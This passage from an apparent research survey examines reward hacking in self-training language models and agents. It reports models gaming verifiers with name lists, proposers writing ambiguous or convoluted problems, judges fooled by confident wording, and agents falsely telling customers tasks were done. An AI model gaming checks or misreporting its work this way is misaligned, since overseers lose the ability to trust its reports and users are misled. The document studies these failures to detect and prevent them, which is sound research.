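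SIMA 2 started in ASKA with low scores on most tasks, so a plausible-looking failure could easily have scored above average. People could check whether this happened by labeling a few hundred of its early videos. Correcting the reward would be harder. Luo and colleagues removed the effect by rendering each attempt again, with all objects not named in the instruction returned to their original places, and scoring the new images. This requires control over the simulator, which researchers seldom have in a commercial game.

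## Language models that set and grade their own problems

A language model can also be the learner, practising on problems that it or a copy of it has written. A *proposer*, which acts as the goal generator, writes a question, and a *solver* attempts it several times. Training rewards both, and they usually start from the same model. People don't have to write the problems, but each problem still needs a correct answer. Unlike the robots and game characters of the earlier systems, this learner can read its goal and may be able to reason about how the grader works.

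### Running code or taking a vote

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, get the answers by running code. One model plays both roles. As proposer, it sees some earlier tasks and writes a short program with an input. Python runs the program, and if there is no error, the output completes the task. As solver, the model has to work out one of the three pieces from the others: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself. Python checks the answer, and a correct one earns 1. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

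r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

The formula gives the proposer the highest reward for tasks the solver hardly ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderately difficult tasks most. With ten attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.9 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds five times.

Practising only on such code tasks, a coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 15.2 points on average on mathematics benchmarks.

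Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted mathematics questions in ordinary language, which Python cannot run. They train two copies of a model in turn. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. In training, the solver earns 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

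The formulas look similar, but s measures how often the solver is right, while p measures only how often it agrees with itself.

### How accurate R-Zero's labels were

R-Zero's labels became less accurate as training went on. The researchers sampled 200 questions after each of the first three rounds, and label accuracy, measured against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79 to 63 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the fall is about 7 to 25 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows these figures and a second set from an appendix, which treats Gemini's answers as correct, along with the solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks. All are for a model with 4 billion parameters.

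| Round | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not given | 42% | 46.5 |

The two sets of figures change in the same direction, but their levels differ. The questions got harder, as the solver from round 1 scored 59 per cent on that round's questions and 47 per cent on those from round 3. GPT-4o and Gemini, which did the marking, probably also make more mistakes on harder questions, so part of the measured fall may come from their errors.

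Wrong labels do not fully explain why training eventually stopped helping. The solver that started with a score of 42.6 was still improving in round 3, when Gemini disagreed with half of the labels. But a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after round 1, when 71 per cent of its labels were correct. The researchers suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety or amplifies its biases. Another test used one set of weights for both roles. Its labels were less accurate in every round, and its benchmark score peaked after the first round.

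Exact answers did not guarantee better results either. In R-Zero's own comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 on mathematics with R-Zero and 46.4 with Absolute Zero. However, R-Zero trained the model on mathematics, while Absolute Zero trained it on code.

### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting works when correct answers agree and mistakes are scattered, but it fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gives the right answer. Suppose the solver gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. The wrong answer will usually win the vote, and sampling more answers makes that more likely. Training then rewards the wrong answer. Under the formula that Luo and colleagues used for robot policies, with β = 1, its share would rise from 40 to 64 per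 cent and the right answer's share would fall from 30 to 18 per cent, making the next vote even more one-sided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. To counter this, it gives more weight to answers that an external tool has confirmed.

In the worst case, the solver stops answering the question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on majority-vote answers to a set of mathematics problems. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00, while its accuracy fell from 44 to 2.4 per cent, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained another small model on competition problems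 that were too hard for it, so nearly all its labels were wrong from the start. Its answers became almost unanimous, and its accuracy fell to zero.

R-Zero has some protection against this because it discards questions on which more than seven of the ten answers agree. A solver that always answered "1" would have no questions left to train on. But the filter also keeps questions with close votes, where the label is least certain.

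*Don't Peek at the Answer* blocks the loop differently. The reward still depends on the vote, but training adjusts only the reasoning that leads up to the answer. Accuracy then stayed close to that of a model trained on the true answers.

### What the proposer gains from a bad question

Rewarding a proposer for difficulty encourages bad questions. For example, the answer to "How many ways can six children form two teams of three?" is 10 if the teams are interchangeable and 20 if one plays in red and the other in blue. If the solver's answers split evenly between 10 and 20, R-Zero's proposer receives the maximum reward of 1, and the question passes the filter. A clear question that the solver answers correctly nine times out of ten gets only 0.2. The filter removes questions on which hardly any answers agree, including some hopeless ones, but it can't distinguish a question with two sensible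 readings from one at the edge of the solver's ability.

Some systems simply pay the proposer for the solver's failures, which is worse. A question with no answer, or with a wrong reference answer, then earns full marks. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, keep this reward but add a condition. The proposer has to supply a solution with each problem, and it earns

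r = V × (1 − s),

where V is 1 if an independent verifier accepts the problem and solution, and 0 otherwise. They tested this on integrals, which are hard to solve but easy to check, because software can differentiate the proposed solution and compare the result with the problem.

The proposer learned to write valid problems first and difficult ones later. At the start of training, only 31 per cent of its problems came with a valid solution. After 50 steps, 65 per cent did, and the valid problems had become slightly easier. They then became harder, and by step 200 the solver's success rate on them had fallen from 42 to 18 per cent, while 76 per cent of all problems were valid.

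A solver trained on these problems raised its score on a test of competition integrals from 28.8 to 51.0 per cent in three rounds. With R-Zero, it reached 31.9 per cent after one round and then declined. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because its proposer started from textbook problems and worked examples while R-Zero started from nothing. For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues had to use a language model as the verifier. The solver's overall score still rose from 56.8 to 69.0 per cent, but an invalid problem that this verifier wrongly accepts again earns full marks if the solver fails.

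Other successors also make the proposer's reward conditional. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) notes that even a reward for medium difficulty leads proposers to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, and it gives no reward for tasks that fail a quality filter. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, gives no reward for difficulty if the solver never succeeds, as in Absolute Zero. The paper acknowledges that some ambiguous and incorrect answers still get through.

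*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds a bonus to the proposer's reward when solvers disagree. The three solvers are one model at two settings and a second model from another developer. Before weighting, the bonus is 0 if all three give the same answer, about 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all differ. After one round, the new solver scored 1.3 points higher than R-Zero's on competition mathematics and 0.6 points lower on school mathematics. Comparing different models can reveal a mistake that one of them makes consistently, but the bonus does not discourage ambiguous questions. The proposer would also earn it if two models interpreted the question about the teams differently.

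### Valid problems that teach nothing

Even with a perfect check of validity, the proposer can game its reward. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proposer was meant to write simpler theorems that would help the solver with a fixed set of 3,323 target problems. Its reward favoured theorems that the solver could prove only occasionally. Over a long run, the proposer learned to write convoluted theorems. More than 80 per cent had conclusions made of several alternatives joined by "or", and they did not help the solver with the targets. Lean could not flag the problem because the theorems were valid and the proofs were correct.

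To fix this, the researchers added a Guide, a copy of the original model that scores each theorem for clarity and relevance to its target. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. Unlike OMNI-EPIC's interest filter, the Guide gives scores that the proposer is trained to raise. The better evidence that this worked is that the share of convoluted theorems stayed low and the solver kept proving more of the targets, with its proofs checked in Lean. The Guide's scores also stayed high throughout, but they would have done so if the proposer had learned to fool it. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than a model almost a hundred times larger did with four attempts at each.

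In a long trial run, the researchers also read the proposer's theorems themselves, looked for flaws and told the Guide to give lower scores to theorems with those flaws. Before the main experiment began, they had therefore seen at least some of the ways this proposer could game the reward.

*CompassPlay* (2026) drops difficulty as the measure. It rewards the proposer if training on a problem would change the solver in the same direction as training on reference problems with known solutions. In its tests, this reward did better than Absolute Zero's on all eight benchmarks, by an average of 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. *D²Evo* (2026) gives the proposer real problems of medium difficulty as examples to imitate. Both methods keep the proposer's problems useful by using some outside problems, which Absolute Zero and R-Zero were designed to avoid. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical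 Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, propose rewarding the variety of the theorems instead, but a proposer can learn to exploit a measure of variety too.

### Judges for work without a correct answer

Neither a program nor a vote can supply the right answer for an essay or a piece of advice, so training on these tasks has to rely on a model's verdict. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey models trained to judge reasoning. They find that these models often become less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question, and that their accuracy in tests may not predict how useful they are in training.

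*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that a judge's scores can drift away from quality even without training. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays. One instance scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, another rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. Human annotators scored every version with the same rubric, without seeing the earlier drafts. The judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round.

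Another instance of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay on its own, gave scores close to the human ones, so using a model as the judge does not by itself explain the gap. The gap appeared when the judge and the writer saw the same number of earlier drafts and comments, and was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers. It was smaller with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the judge and the writer to misinterpret the rubric in the same way. For LMA3 and SIMA 2, whose goals and verdicts came from the same kind of model, the result suggests that the judge should at least assess each attempt without seeing the history of earlier ones. Training could still exploit any mistake that the judge makes every time.

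*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge along with the proposer and solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced, rather than by its own judgment. In some pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's, because only the solver has been trained to answer. In others, an answer that the models assembled by splitting the task into parts counts as better than one written in a single attempt. The method scored 8.0 points higher than the baselines on open-ended tasks and kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines declined after two.

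These labels do not depend on the judge's own bias, but they introduce other assumptions. Answers assembled from parts tend to be more comprehensive, so the judge might learn to prefer thoroughness even where a short answer would be better. The proposer also gets a higher reward when the solver's answers score worse, and nothing checks that the task can be answered well. Chu and colleagues limit the harm by training the solver only on the tasks where its scores vary most.

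### Passing a logic check without finding the rule

Programmed checks can be too loose as well. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explains which go east. For example, if an eastbound train has a red car and a westbound train has a blue one, a good rule is that trains with a red car go east. The usual verifier tests only whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one without finding a general rule.

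To detect this, the researchers gave every train and car a new name, left their colours and other features unchanged, and tested the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming but a list of names doesn't, so an answer that passes only the first test counts as a shortcut.

GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open model Olmo 3 took shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. The models took 40 shortcuts at the ten easier levels and 458 at the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers listed the trains openly, while others had the form of a general rule but still depended on the names of particular cars, which someone skimming the answers could easily miss.

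All the models that took shortcuts had been trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, and the others had not. This comparison alone cannot show that the training caused the shortcuts, because the models also differ in age, size and ability.

### Agents that report success falsely

An agent can also mislead whoever judges its work by saying that it has finished a task when it has not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 attempts by eight recent models at customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or arranging a refund. The test's database records whether the agent made the change. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those cases (36 per cent of failures and 6 per cent of all attempts) they told the customer that the task was done.

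In a second test, agents operated simulated apps and had to record either success or failure when they finished. Agents claimed success in 76 per cent of the 1,879 failed attempts with a recorded status. The sample covers older models and only the agent designs that sometimes admitted failure. Neither test shows whether an agent knew its report was false, so some of the false reports may be honest mistakes.

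Model-based judges were poor at catching false reports of success. Advani tried five judges with five prompts, and gave them the full specification of what the agent was supposed to do. Given one false report and one real success from the customer-service tasks, the best judge would rate the false one as more suspicious only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the app test, where judges had to tell false claims from admitted failures, the best figure was 54 per cent.

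The judges relied on how the conversation ended. If the agent used phrases that assert completion, they rated the task about 0.3 more complete on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not it was. The app agents wrote no closing message, and the number and complexity of their actions swayed the judges. The problem remained even after the judges were told that reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change. If a judge with this bias supplied the reward, an agent could earn more by sounding certain or taking more actions, even if it failed the task.

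Simple classifiers that count words or actions did much better, at 83 and 95 per cent on tasks they had not seen. They are useful for choosing which conversations a person should check. They would probably soon fail as a reward, since an agent could learn to avoid the wording they detect.

In the customer-service test, false reports made up 3 per cent of failures in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, compared with 45 per cent in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in the shop tasks. Only the telecom tasks allowed this check, so other differences between the three areas may have contributed to the gap.

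### Whether understanding the goal is enough

If a model games a task because it has misunderstood what people want, better understanding should solve the problem. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this with the AI Safety Gridworlds, small games from 2017 in which the agent's reward can differ from a hidden score for what the designer wants. They turned the games into text and left the aim out of the instructions. In one game, a boat race, the agent earns reward for entering squares marked with arrows, while the hidden score measures progress round the course.

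| Model | Told to complete laps? | Reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Yes | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 9.4 | 12.7 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that stating the goal helps but does not remove the failure. Their boat race results support a narrower conclusion, that understanding the goal improves play. The results are little evidence about whether understanding prevents gaming, because an agent that games a task gets a high reward and a low hidden score, and these agents mostly played badly. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two squares, much like the boat in CoastRunners, but it earned less reward than the model that completed laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a negative reward before it knew the goal, and both its reward and its hidden score rose afterwards.

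Another of the games shows that a model can also behave well without understanding the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on letting people switch it off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square that interrupts the agent for an object to collect, and so walked straight into it.

The researchers also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the games' rewards. The rewards rose, but the hidden scores did not improve and sometimes fell. The models could already earn some reward, so they settled on that behaviour before finding the safer alternative. Prompts encouraging exploration did not change this.

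Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come closer to testing what happens when a model knows what people want. In one of their eight settings, a programming task includes a test that expects a wrong output. The model sees the mismatch and can decline to submit anything, but many models still wrote code that passed the faulty test. Telling models not to exploit a particular feature of a task reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it. A model that keeps exploiting the feature after such an instruction almost certainly knows that the behaviour is unwanted, although it may not connect the instruction with what it is doing.

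More reasoning did not reliably reduce gaming. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed the tasks more at the higher level, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning at all. The increase in gaming after reinforcement learning was clearer, averaging 301 per cent on programming tasks and 43 per cent on the others.

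Helff and colleagues trained two identical models on the train puzzles, one with the loose verifier and one with the verifier that renames the trains. The model trained with the loose verifier increasingly gave answers that passed the original test but failed after the trains were renamed, while the other hardly ever did. Both models started with the same ability to understand the request for a general rule, so the difference came from the loose verifier, which also rewarded lists of names.

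## Specification when goals are unlimited and written in sentences

Helff and colleagues could fix the train puzzles because they had a single verifier to examine. An open-ended system may have a different reward for each of several thousand goals, too many for anyone to examine. Theoretical work on reward functions gives some idea of what to expect from the unchecked ones.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

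Suppose a *true reward* expresses what people want, but the agent trains on a *proxy*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether improving a policy by the proxy could ever make it worse by the true reward. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π. The two rewards are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

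J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Switching from π to π′ then looks like progress during training but makes the result worse. If no two such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot's return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
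|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

The first proxy gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen and is still safe, but only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Most trained policies are stochastic, meaning they choose actions with certain probabilities. Suppose the robot can clean the attic half of the time. This earns 0.5 from both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. The proxy now gives the worse policy a higher reward, so the pair is hackable.

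Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is *trivial* or the two are *equivalent*. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, and equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The weights are the rewards. If two reward functions assign different weights, there is usually a small change to the policy that raises one return and lowers the other. For example, suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning either the attic or the bedroom, while the proxy gives 1 only for the attic. If the robot cleans the attic one percentage point more often and the bedroom two points less often, the proxy return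 rises by 0.01 and the true return falls by 0.01.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not help, because both sets still leave room for small changes of this kind. A finite set of policies, however, always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition, missing from the original theorem, that excludes a rare special case.) This exception offers little protection in practice, since training usually adjusts a neural network in small steps through a continuous range of policies.

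The 2026 paper also proves a similar result for simulated worlds. Even with a perfect reward, an agent trained in an imperfect simulation may come to prefer a policy that does worse in reality. Over large sets of policies, this is possible unless the simulation ranks all policies as reality does or ranks them all equally. SIMA 2 practised in worlds generated by Genie 3, so errors by the judge and errors in the simulation could both have misled it.

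*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the very strict definition of hackability clearly too restrictive. It argues that a definition of reward hacking should start from proxies that are reasonable to begin with, and should cover only cases where maximising the proxy leads to a low true reward. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their theorem means that almost no proxy is guaranteed against hacking, but it does not predict how often agents will exploit one.

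### One proxy for every goal

An engineer with a single reward can manage without a guarantee by watching the agent and correcting the reward when something goes wrong. The researchers who trained driving agents all worked this way. An agent with many goals has a separate pair of true and proxy rewards for each goal, and the theorem applies to every pair. Nearly all pairs will be hackable, because two rewards rarely rank every possible policy the same way.

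Spot checks can only partly show how many goals an agent would exploit. LMA3 collected about 9,000 goal descriptions. Suppose somebody had trained an agent on all of them, checked 300 at random and found no gaming. The usual 95 per cent upper confidence bound would put the rate of gaming at about 1 per cent, so up to about 90 goals could still be gamed, and the check would not identify them. A random sample can also mislead if the agent practises some goals more often than others, as a curriculum is meant to ensure.

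### How a curriculum can favour gameable goals

Choosing goals by learning progress can favour goals for which the agent is learning to fool the judge. A short calculation shows when this effect is strongest.

Let s be the share of attempts at a goal that truly succeed. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of failures that the judge passes, and b the false-negative rate, the share of successes that it rejects. Measured success is then

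m = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

If b stays constant, the change in measured success between two tests is

Δm = (1 − a − b)Δs + (1 − s)Δa,

where Δ means "change in". (For large changes, the equation is exact if a is the later value and s the earlier one.) The first term is real progress, reduced by the judge's errors. The second comes entirely from failures that have become more likely to pass. It is largest when s = 0, so it matters most for impossible goals.

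The table gives four invented goals, with b = 10 per cent for each.

| Goal | True success | False-positive rate | Measured success | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible, and improving | 20% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 22% → 47.5% | 0.255 |
| Impossible, with a lenient judge | 0% → 0% | 40% → 40% | 40% → 40% | 0 |
| Impossible, with failures that pass more and more often | 0% → 0% | 5% → 35% | 5% → 35% | 0.30 |
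| Nearly mastered, with failures that pass more and more often | 90% → 90% | 5% → 35% | 81.5% → 84.5% | 0.03 |

An agent that practised these goals in proportion to its learning progress on each would spend just over half of its time on the third. It would spend none on a goal whose judge is merely lenient, such as the second.

A judge's false-positive rate can rise even if the judge never changes, because the rate depends on how the agent fails. For example, the robot arm that Luo and colleagues trained on Robometer's scores came to open both the right drawer and the wrong one more often. If a simpler judge had passed every attempt in which a drawer opened, its false-positive rate would have doubled from 17 to 34 per cent of failures, based on the simulation figures. Measured success would have risen by 21 percentage points, with about half of the increase coming from wrong drawers.

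Weak judges also understate real progress. The factor 1 − a − b equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1. The best model that Navasardyan and colleagues tested on robot videos had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which gives a factor of 0.54. If its false-positive rate stayed constant, a real gain of 30 points would appear as 16. On assembly tasks, where no model scored above 0.60, the same gain would appear as 6 points at most. When the goal is impossible, a 30-point rise in the false-positive rate raises measured success by the full 30 points.

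The error is hard to notice later. Once the judge passes nearly all failures, measured success levels off and learning progress falls to zero, as it would for a skill the agent had mastered. Repairing the judge can make the problem worse for a while if the curriculum uses the absolute value of learning progress. A fall in the false-positive rate from 35 to 5 per cent looks like the agent forgetting a skill, so the curriculum sends the agent back to practise the impossible goal.

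Choosing goals of medium difficulty, as DiCode does, is riskier still. If a judge wrongly passes half of the failed attempts at an impossible goal, that goal looks like one of medium difficulty, so it would get the highest value and keep it. DiCode avoided this because the game itself recorded success.

How often curricula go wrong in this way is unknown. The papers on LMA3, OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2 do not report how their judges' error rates changed during training, and MAGELLAN worked with an error-free signal. Researchers could find out by having people label recent attempts and solving the first equation for true success:

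s = (m − a) / (1 − a − b).

For the third goal in the table, using the current false-positive rate of 35 per cent gives a true success rate of zero, which is correct. Using the old rate of 5 per cent would give a success rate of 35 per cent, so labels from the start of training are no use. It would make sense to start labelling with the goals that seem to be improving fastest. Labelling 30 attempts at each of the top 100 takes 3,000 labels, compared with 270,000 for all 9,000 goals.

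### What a sentence leaves open

The definition of hackability assumes a true reward. If a language model writes "hide an object" as a goal, nobody has a particular intention that the reward could fail to match. The nearest substitute is what people would accept as hiding an object, and people may disagree about that.

The theorem implies that when a sentence has two readings, a useful proxy is safe under both only if it ranks all policies as each reading does. If the readings rank some policies differently, no proxy can do this, so any useful proxy is hackable under at least one of them. Better reward code cannot solve this problem, because the ambiguity is in the sentence. Small differences in wording can matter too. In Motif, rewording the prompt while keeping its basic meaning changed whether the agent learned to cheat.

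One remedy, suggested by Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, is to translate an ambiguous goal into a range of possible programs, each with a probability. For "bring me the light box", a reward might give 0.6 for the box that weighs least and 0.4 for the palest one. An agent would earn the most from a box that is both. If no box is both, it would fetch the one that weighs least, and be wrong whenever the person meant the colour.

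Sentences also leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, discuss a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path after training, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not mention vases. As a rule of thumb for safely leaving details out of a reward like the cleaning robot's, Skalse and colleagues say that the omitted details must not matter more, taken together, than any single detail that stays in. An instruction about boxes fails this test because it leaves out the vase, the floor and anybody standing in the way. Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when it serves as a proxy for everything people value.

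Vague words cause a different problem. Colas and colleagues mention that LMA3 could set itself the goal to "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer". This reduces "tidy" to one act that is easy to check, so a kitchen strewn with peelings would pass as long as the knife was in the drawer. If "tidy" is instead left undefined and a judge decides, some kitchens will be borderline, and the judge's error rate on them has no clear meaning because people disagree about the right answer. Training can make borderline kitchens more common. If a kitchen either passes or fails, tidying beyond the pass mark adds no reward, and discounting shrinks the reward for finishing later. The agent therefore has a reason to stop at the least tidy kitchen the judge will accept.

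### Goals about whole histories

Some clear goals do not fit the usual kind of reward function, called a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened before. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

No Markov reward can express the goal "always move in the same direction" for an agent on a grid whose state records only its position. The agent may choose north, south, east or west, but must then keep to it. A reward for this goal would have to make those four policies, and no others, optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that this is impossible because any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is also optimal. If going east and going north are both best from every square, an agent that zigzags between them does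 just as well. The same argument shows that no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, so a goal such as "be unpredictable" cannot be turned into a reward of this kind.

Abel and colleagues considered three ways of defining a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, and as a ranking of the possible sequences of events. Each definition allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. The researchers also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in very small environments. Under almost all the conditions they tried, some of these sets were inexpressible, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

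They also found an efficient method that produces a suitable reward whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. The method requires a complete model of the environment and a precise account of which policies are acceptable, and someone who has just read a new goal sentence has neither.

The usual solution is to let the reward depend on a memory of earlier events. If the state also records the agent's first move, a reward for repeating that move expresses the grid task exactly. LMA3's judge had such a memory because it read the whole episode. The agent needs the memory too, because otherwise it can't distinguish between situations that require different actions. A reward could in principle depend on the entire history, but Abel and colleagues warn that learning becomes much harder as the history gets longer.

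They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. A reward program for putting a knife away that is correct in one kitchen may therefore need rewriting when the agent moves to another.

### What people's own goals contain

To study the goals people invent, Davidson and colleagues placed participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to make up a single-player game with a scoring system. They translated 98 of these games by hand into programs that can score a recording of someone playing.

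Most of the games depended on the order of events. A program could require that the player hold a ball and that the ball then move without being held and come to rest in a bin. Some games also included preparations or rules for when to stop. In one participant's game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A reward based only on the block's final position would leave out whether the player threw the block, stayed on the rug or broke anything.

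The researchers broke the games down into 126 kinds of building block, such as an object being in motion while nobody holds it. The five most common accounted for 47.5 per cent of all uses, but half appeared only once. An engineer could cover much of what people want with a short list of tested conditions, which is how DiCode builds its goals. Other goals would keep requiring new conditions, and each new condition could contain a mistake.

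The participants relied on unstated common sense. They threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls or throwing the laptop. One participant who used a large beach ball specified that it should land *on* the bin, because it would not fit inside.

These games were unusually easy to turn into programs because each had to have a score. Even so, Davidson and colleagues left out six as unclear or underspecified and two as too complex. They also assume their translations lost some meaning. For rare conditions that were hard to program, they preferred false negatives to false positives, which is safer if an agent will train on the result. They doubt that a goal such as doing well in school could become a single program.

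They also built a system that invents new games in the same programming language. People rated its games much like human ones when the games resembled something a participant had made, but found the more unusual ones harder to understand and less human-like. In one of the unusual games, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks, but the scoring rule subtracts four points for each golf ball that ends up in the bin. An agent trained on that score would learn not to throw the balls in. The system did not use a language model, and a current one would probably avoid such an obvious contradiction, but the example shows that a goal and its score can conflict even before an agent looks for a loophole.

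### Whether common sense can complete the goal

Researchers disagree about how far language models can fill these gaps. Colas and colleagues treat the language model in LMA3 as a crude stand-in for human culture. People learn most of their goals from one another, so an agent that learns alone is unlikely to discover goals that people care about. A model trained on human text reflects some of people's interests and common sense, which hand-written rewards lack.

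Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, writing before such models were widely available, compare a reward function to a contract. Economists and lawyers have long held that contracts cannot cover everything. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 seems complete, but it leaves out exceptions that both sides intend, such as when a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons and that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The first two columns of the table adapt their comparison, and the third applies it to systems such as LMA3 and Eureka.

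| Why contracts have gaps | Counterpart in rewards | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Unforeseen side effects | It can suggest many that a designer would overlook |
| Drafting takes effort | Engineering takes effort | Writing a reward becomes very cheap |
| A court cannot verify some facts | Known methods cannot turn some aims into a workable reward | It can judge more kinds of goal, but only from what it is shown |
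| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | Revision is cheap, but somebody must notice the problem |

A human worker paid only for moving boxes would still walk round a vase in the way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by *implied terms*, obligations that a community reads into a contract although nobody wrote them down. The worker can predict that others would condemn breaking the vase, and expects a pay deduction, a bad reputation or guilt if it breaks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not think that programming in a fixed list of norms would solve the problem, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, people may not care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. They conjecture that AI systems will need the human ability to predict what a community would condemn.

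Language models partly have this ability, which gives their defenders a good reply. In the Housekeep experiments, for example, a language model rejected most of the wrong places for household objects without anyone writing rules about where things belong. On this view, language models now supply the missing part described in the contract argument.

The best answer to that reply is that a worker both predicts disapproval and suffers its consequences. A robot's reward has to include those consequences. A judge's information about the value of vases makes no difference if it is prompted to check only whether the boxes have been moved, or if the camera does not show the floor. Giving the agent itself this information is not enough either, because models have kept exploiting tasks after being told not to.

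The comparison with courts is also weak in one respect, which favours the sceptics. A court can fill gaps in a contract partly because the same parties rarely return with the same dispute. An agent in training may have millions of attempts scored by the same judge and adjust its behaviour after each one, so even a mistake the judge rarely makes at first can become common.

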